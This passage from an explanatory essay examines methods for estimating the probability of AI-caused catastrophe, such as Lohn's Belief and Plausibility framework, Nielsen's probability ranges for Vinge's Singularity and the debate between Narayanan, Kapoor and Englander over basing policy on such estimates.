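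But a record of good forecasts is weak evidence that someone can judge the probability of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster will greatly exaggerate any one-in-a-million risk. Yet with one common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better. Skill at predicting elections also doesn't show that someone can predict what an unprecedented kind of mind will want.

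A single number also hides how much we don't know. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, so you might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. But you know of only one star among the six sides, so the evidence supports a chance of at least 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have stars, so the chance could be as high as 4/6, which Lohn calls Plausibility. The gap between them represents your ignorance of the three unseen sides.

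Lohn suggests asking experts how strong the evidence is for and against a claim, and counting the remainder as ignorance. An expert might put the evidence for the emergence claim at 0.05, the evidence against at 0.25 and her ignorance at 0.7. Her Belief would be 0.05 and her Plausibility 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Lohn calculates a probability from the evidence alone, which gives 0.05/(0.05 + 0.25), or about 17%. This assumes that what we haven't seen resembles what we have. That may be reasonable for a die, but a superintelligence could differ greatly from the simple agents and language models that researchers have studied.

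Lohn also shows why it matters whether experts rely on the same evidence. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe, another is 20% certain, and neither has any evidence against it. If their evidence is independent, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32. If they have read the same articles, it should be something like an average of their views. Lohn acknowledges that different ways of combining evidence can give very different results, and that people may be no better at estimating Belief than probability.

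Another approach is to give a range. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Nielsen considers a three-step prediction by the novelist Vernor Vinge. First, within a century, people build a computer at least as intelligent as a human. Second, such computers rapidly make themselves far more intelligent. Third, this transforms the world beyond recognition. Nielsen thinks a reasonable person could give the first step any probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and the same for the second if the first happens. For the third, he allows 0.2 to 0.9. Anyone outside these ranges would be claiming an understanding of minds and computers that nobody had. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a range of 0.2% to 73% for the whole prediction. With narrower ranges for people of moderate views, he gets roughly 1% to 50%.

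A range is most useful when every number in it leads to the same decision. Suppose a developer is relying on concern to emerge unaided. She gives this a chance between 0.05 and 0.6. If it does emerge, she gives it a chance between 0.3 and 0.9 of lasting, and if it lasts, a chance in the same range of protecting humans. Her overall range runs from about 0.5% to 49%. If she needs to be 99% sure before she builds the machine, every number in the range is too low, so she doesn't need to narrow it. If she needed to be only 30% sure, the range wouldn't settle the decision, because it includes numbers above and below 30%.

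The ends of a range also depend on how we divide the argument into steps. One of Nielsen's readers suggested adding a step between the second and the third. Nielsen replied that this would change nothing, because the two halves of the divided step must multiply to the same probability as before. The reader answered that if each half gets a range of 0.2 to 0.9, the original step now has a range of 0.04 to 0.81. Although Nielsen is right about any one person's consistent probabilities, the reader is right that giving every uncertain step the same wide range will produce different answers for different lists of steps, much as the principle of indifference does.

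Multiplying ranges can also give a misleading idea of what is typical. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty is very wide. Suppose an outcome requires three steps, and the true chance of each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, independently of the others. The average chance of the outcome is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. But half the possible combinations, those with two or three low values, give less than 1%. Bates is right that the average doesn't describe the most likely situation, but it still determines the expected value of a single decision with a fixed gain and loss.

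Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They say a forecaster can justify such an estimate with past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgement. Scientists can estimate the danger from a huge asteroid because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. AI has no suitable past cases and no theory of this kind, which leaves only judgement. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records spent months trying to persuade one another. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was still 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the skilled forecasters.

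Their best reason is fairness to the people a policy restricts. A government that stops someone from releasing a model should be able to explain why, and "a forecaster felt that the risk was 10%" is a poor explanation. They don't object to companies using such forecasts in their own decisions. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

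Aryeh Englander replied that this uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about what would increase it. Englander thinks policies should also do good on balance if the risk is high. Requiring a policy to be worthwhile even when the risk is negligible would rule out many sensible precautions, such as lifeboats, which are a waste of money on a ship that never sinks.
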